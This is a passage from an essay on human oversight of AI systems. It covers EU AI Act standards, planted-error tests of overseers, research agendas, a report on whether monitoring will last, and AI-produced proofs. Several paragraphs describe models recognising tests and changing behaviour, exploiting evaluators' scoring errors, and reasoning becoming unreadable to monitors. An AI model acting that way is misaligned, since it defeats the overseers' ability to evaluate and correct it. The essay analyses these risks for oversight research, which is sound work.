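| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
| December 2027 | Article 14 starts to apply |

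The Commission asked for the standards more than a year before the Act became law, and the first one still took 41 months. That is longer than any lead time in the earlier timing calculation, which favoured starting early once the lead time reached two years. But the regulation also cites slow progress in setting up national authorities, and it does not attribute the delay to missing research on overseers. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. If that is right, more experiments on overseers would not have fixed the main problem.

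### A duty that is hard to test

A company that wanted to comply early with human oversight requirements would struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise their own automation bias, or when they understand a system well enough. Manheim and Homewood warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that such requirements could write vague and inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into law.

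In the summer of 2025, the Dagstuhl seminar brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. One of its working groups proposed ways to evaluate oversight.

| What to evaluate | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| The organisation | Documentation, costs, overall success |
| The overseers | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental workload |
| The AI system | Performance with and without oversight |
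| The supporting tools | How well people can interpret them, how well they help detect faults |
| Interventions | Time to resolve a problem, adherence to protocol |

These measures can conflict, since an organisation may keep perfect records of reviews that caught nothing. Comparing performance with and without oversight comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to achieve. The group did not set a pass mark for any of the measures. The legal specialists at the seminar explained that this is difficult because deciding how much oversight is "sufficient" requires a value judgment as well as legal criteria.

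Participants had questions even about the stop button. The group that discussed hiring platforms asked what a "safe state" would be for a system that does not work in real time. If someone stops such a system after it has rejected 300 of 500 applicants, the overseer still has to decide what happens to those 300. Participants who discussed self-driving cars were unsure whether a safe state always exists.

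At the end of the week, the participants planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable. In March 2026, Gaube and colleagues, many of whom had attended, published a template for documenting who monitors a system, which signals they receive and how they can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helps an organisation notice gaps in its plans, but it doesn't measure how many errors people catch. They write that compliance criteria are still difficult to turn into practical tests.

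Planted errors could provide such a test, but it would require many cases. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a team catches at least 90% of serious errors. A test that allows no misses would need 29 planted errors, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But a team that catches 95% of errors would pass this test less than a quarter of the time (0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23). To give that team an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would need about 200 planted errors and could allow up to 12 misses. If one case in 20 contained a planted error, the team would have to review 4,000 cases. A large hospital or recruitment firm could spread these over a year of normal work, but a small company probably couldn't. The regulator would also have to limit how much sound work the team may reject.

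If the duty takes effect without a test, organisations may appoint overseers mainly to show that they have some. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of control, and that overseers may be blamed for failures they had no real power to prevent. If a company used an overseer's presence to justify dropping another safeguard, someone harmed by an automated decision could be worse off than with no overseer.

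### Fixing today's interface in a standard

A standard could specify what to build, but it might do so too early. If the EU had adopted a standard in 2025 that required a permission prompt before every consequential action by an agent, companies would have had a legal reason to keep an interface that let through 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Switching to a classifier might have put them in breach.

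The draft standard on human oversight seems to avoid the worst of this. The German standards institute DIN published the draft's table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, and sets requirements for functions such as overriding or reversing an output. These categories could still apply after screen designs change. Other clauses cover how quickly people must react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Gaube and colleagues expect such cases in systems of many interacting agents and suggest setting limits on those systems in advance.

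The clauses on being aware of automation bias and testing for it together take up less than a page, while those on remote biometric identification run over three pages. The biometric section does cover how to keep the two reviewers independent, and the calculation above shows why that matters.

Speeding up the process creates another risk. After the missed deadlines, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided that an AI standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. They would then address the consultation comments in the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. It gets guidance to companies sooner, but a required test may stay in the first version even if an expert points out that it doesn't work.

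According to DIN, the German consultation on the draft oversight standard ran from August to 7 October 2026. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will have grown about twentyfold between the draft's publication and the day Article 14 first applies. The standard is more likely to remain useful through that growth if it prescribes a test of oversight rather than a particular interface design. It could require companies to plant errors, report how many their overseers catch, and repeat the test after each major change of model. Researchers would first have to show that such tests predict how well overseers perform in ordinary work, which nobody has done for AI agents.

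Governments can also issue guidance, which is easier to replace than a harmonised standard. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide of more than 30 pages on Article 14. Such guidance doesn't give companies the presumption of compliance that a standard does, but an agency can withdraw a bad recommendation without waiting for a European committee.

### Who asks for the research

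The British government's AISI explicitly asks for experiments on overseers. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes a research area of its funding programme, the Alignment Project. It gives no budget or number of posts for the area, so it is unclear how much work the institute expects to pay for.

Part of the call is about people who rate AI output for training. Its questions include whether to give more weight to confident raters, whether discussion improves raters' judgments, and whether giving them more time to think justifies collecting fewer ratings. The experiment by Carro and colleagues bears on the first two. Weighting votes by confidence helped their judges, but discussion after the debate did not, and neither result depended on a particular interface.

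Another part calls for tests of debate and similar methods with human participants. In some earlier experiments, dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language. Researchers proposed "cross-examination" as a remedy, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy cannot tailor its answer to what the opponent has argued since, so it may reveal an inconsistency. Researchers can save a copy of a model but can only approximate this with human debaters, so cross-examination is one of the topics that better AI has made easier to study.

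The last part comes closest to interface research. AISI expects software to do most of the monitoring of agents, but people to confirm any disruptive response to an alarm. It therefore wants trials of how people audit suspicious activity, with and without AI tools, especially auditors who don't know the code and who see almost only harmless cases. Both conditions will become more common as agents improve.

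Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* sets different priorities. It lists problems that the company's alignment researchers want outsiders to work on, including monitoring models with other models, reading their internal states, and scalable oversight. It has no heading for interfaces or for experiments on human overseers. Anthropic says the list is incomplete and has itself run the largest experiment on permission prompts, so the omission doesn't mean it considers the subject worthless.

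The list does include human error, but as a problem for training methods to overcome. Suppose human evaluators give a 6 to a sound answer that admits a doubt and deserves a 9, and an 8 to a polished but wrong answer that deserves a 2. Training on these scores favours the wrong answer, as Wentworth warned about human feedback, and a model that can predict the evaluators' errors can learn to exploit them. Anthropic asks for ways to derive better scores from the faulty ones, partly with AI assistance. An interface study could help evaluators make smaller errors in the first place, for example by finding a display that leads them to give the wrong answer a 4 instead of an 8. Such studies would also help researchers working on training, who need to know how large the errors are and which answers they affect.

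The two documents show that a psychologist who wants to start now can find questions a public funder has already written down, which Irving and Askell could not offer in 2019. Neither document settles whether this work deserves more money than research on a model's internals.

### Techniques that work for now

In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on whether the existing ways of overseeing AI will last. It draws on published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that current techniques largely work well on today's systems. These techniques include monitoring what models do, reading their written reasoning, testing how they behave and examining their internal activity.

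These techniques depend on features of current models that may not last. For now, models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, they have only a limited ability to cheat on tests of their behaviour, and researchers can interpret some of what happens inside them. The report identifies more than twenty ways these features could disappear. One is already happening, as leading models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Another is a switch to designs that reason entirely in internal states, though the experts disagreed about whether this will happen.

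These are judgments about the future, not measurements. They cover the period before AI systems fully automate AI research and exclude systems far beyond human ability. In a personal note on the report, Taylor rates present oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and says today's conditions are easy compared with what may come.

People who favour waiting can use the report to argue against much current interface design. If the next generation of models stopped writing down their reasoning, a review screen that displays an agent's reasoning would have little to show, and training reviewers to read it would lose most of its value. The report is mainly about what models reveal and how specialists or other AI systems can detect it, so better screens would not prevent most of the losses it describes.

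The same findings are also a reason for researchers to hurry. Developers can still choose to keep reasoning readable, and they are more likely to accept the drawbacks if someone has measured the benefit. A team could give two groups of reviewers the same action traces with the same planted errors, but show the written reasoning to only one group. If reviewers caught 50% of the errors with the reasoning and 20% without it, a company considering a new design would know roughly what its reviewers would lose. If they caught as many or more without it, which is possible because agents' reasoning sometimes misleads, the company could worry less about this particular loss. Either result would be most useful before the company chose its design.

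AISI also warns that some losses could go unnoticed because few developers routinely track these features. Starting measurements now would provide a baseline.

### Mathematics, where output already outruns reviewers

Mathematicians already have more AI work than they can check, but they had one important tool before they needed it. Programmers had spent decades developing proof-checking software, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and a computer had already checked the proof before it was published. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the result settles half of a Millennium Prize problem.

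A committee of five outside experts still had to examine the proof, which it accepted in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee, which included Douglas and Gross, also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof relied. A proof checker would not detect the missing credit, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

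| Check | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Does each step follow from the previous ones? | Proof-checking software |
| Do the formal definitions describe the intended problem? | People |
| Does the work credit earlier results? | People |
| Do the authors understand their own paper? | People |

The second check is the most like overseeing an agent. Software can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, just as tests can confirm that code does what the tests require. If the statement leaves out a condition, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A mathematician can usually review a short statement far faster than a long proof, so the software leaves people much less to check. An agent's overseer rarely has this advantage, because nobody can give a complete formal definition of, for example, which old branches a user wants to delete.

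Ordinary papers also can't get the attention of five experts, as one famous proof did. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited authors to five submissions each and required a video of an author explaining each paper. It made the submissions public, with the authors' names, and allowed both authors and reviewers to use AI.

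The video checks whether a person understands the paper, which a proof checker can't do. It also moves some of the work from reviewers to authors, although watching every video once would still take about 278 hours if each lasted ten minutes. The committee calls its rules experimental, and nobody yet knows how well they work. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system had written. To measure how much this matters, the organisers could ask volunteers to present papers they had never worked on, mix those videos with genuine ones, and count how often experts tell them apart. A team could have run that test in 2025, before submissions doubled.
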